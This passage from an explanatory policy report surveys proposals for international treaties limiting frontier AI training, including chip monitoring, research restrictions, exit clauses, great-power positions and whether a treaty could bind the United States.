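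Governments would check compliance mainly by locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. States that broke the rules or did not join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt dangerous projects.

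The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that governments might also prohibit work on decentralised training methods, because these methods could make illegal training harder to find. Research is far more difficult to monitor than a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

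Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits, risk leaks of sensitive information and end the American lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe a version that would build up to the full agreement in stages.

### How would a limit end?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when the parties to an agreement should relax a limit on training compute. The question matters at the start of negotiations because governments may refuse to join if they can't see a way out. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end, and they mainly dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

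Finke's example assumes an agreement among NATO's members and China, with a limit on compute and no way for one party to shut down another's AI development. Reputation would be the main reason to comply. Finke recommends that the limit run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A fixed period avoids the need to define "safe" before anyone knows how to measure it. But companies that expected the limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a rapid expansion, and anyone who wanted it to end would know when to lobby.

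A party could also leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, a party would have time to respond. The notice period is short by treaty standards, and may not give the other parties enough time to persuade a government to stay.

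| Route | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, according to Druzin and colleagues | All states | A serious threat to life, even if uncertain | Human rights courts and committees, where they have jurisdiction |
| Protocol to the Framework Convention | States that join it | Whatever class of model the protocol defines | Probably government reports to the Conference of the Parties |
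| Global framework convention, Villalobos and Maas | States that join it | Listed bans at once; other duties through protocols | An existing or new international body |
| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | States, including the United States and China | Development above a compute threshold | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections |
| Ban on larger training runs, Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10^22 operations; restricted research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers |
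| Limit with an exit, Finke | NATO's members and China, in the example | Training above a compute limit | Methods from other proposals; mainly reputation encourages compliance |

### What the main powers want

Neither the United States, China nor the EU appears to have proposed a binding treaty specifically on frontier models.

The United States prefers voluntary arrangements. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an Arab News commentary on the Paris and New Delhi summits, describes the US position as accepting voluntary coordination between countries but opposing supranational constraints. Domestically, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Companies may refuse. US exchanges with China in 2026 have not produced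 a binding duty either.

China has called for a larger role for the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions about an international AI institution. The initiative also emphasised equal access to AI, as did the resolution China sponsored at the General Assembly in 2024. Supporting an institution is compatible with a treaty on frontier models but doesn't amount to proposing one.

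The EU is the most supportive of binding rules, as its ratification of the Framework Convention shows. But it put its duties on frontier developers in the AI Act, and didn't call for equivalent duties when it argued publicly for the convention.

### Can a treaty bind the United States?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to control American AI development from outside. The UN has no real power over an issue if a major state objects, and Leicht cannot see Washington letting foreign governments decide its AI policy. Leicht expects American resistance to outlast the Trump administration, because a Democratic president would not welcome foreign regulation of American AI companies either.

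Leicht argues that foreign regulation of technology works best when few people are paying attention and mid-level officials can settle the details. Europe's data protection law benefited from these conditions. But AI is now a major political issue, US officials watch closely for foreign rules that affect American companies, and European governments fear retaliation.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. Publicly announcing a plan to constrain the United States through treaties makes Americans more hostile to treaties and lets opponents dismiss American safety rules as European. Campaigners also lose influence in their own countries, where governments want to hear about national interests. Leicht would rather they worked on defending against misuse, protecting their economies and preventing conflict. A country that became strong enough this way might eventually influence AI development.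 Allied democracies could gain influence by building their own frontier models, but Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that this probably wouldn't happen.

The United States weakened the Framework Convention's rules on companies during the negotiations and then did not ratify it. To ratify a formal treaty, the United States also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is difficult to get even when the president supports the treaty.

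But Leicht's argument is mainly about rules that other countries try to impose on the United States. A treaty binds the United States only if it agrees, and the proposals from Scholefield and Scher and their colleagues both depend on that agreement. The question is whether an American government might ever want one. Finke points out that governments accepted international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as an intrusion on their sovereignty, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. A similar belief about AI could change American policy in a way that foreign pressure could not. Leicht reasonably responds that people who want a treaty still have to explain how this change will happen.

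An episode in June 2026 supports arguments both for and against treaty duties. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused concern. The article treats this as evidence that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI and give up on stopping its development. The episode does show how little one country gains by stopping one company, but that is also the usual reason for a common rule. It also shows that Washington is willing to stop a leading model when it sees a danger to itself.

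According to *local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, China's record in areas such as technology regulation suggests that treaty mechanisms might not work there. If China signed, other parties would therefore also want inspections that did not depend on Chinese officials' reports. China would presumably want the same from the United States.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable middle powers can gain influence through certification and independent audits. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that these countries cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but can build the institutions such treaties would need. Nearly all of these countries' evaluation bodies still lack the power to act on what they find. Their governments could grant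 that power without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but it would apply to American and Chinese developers only where they did business in those middle powers.
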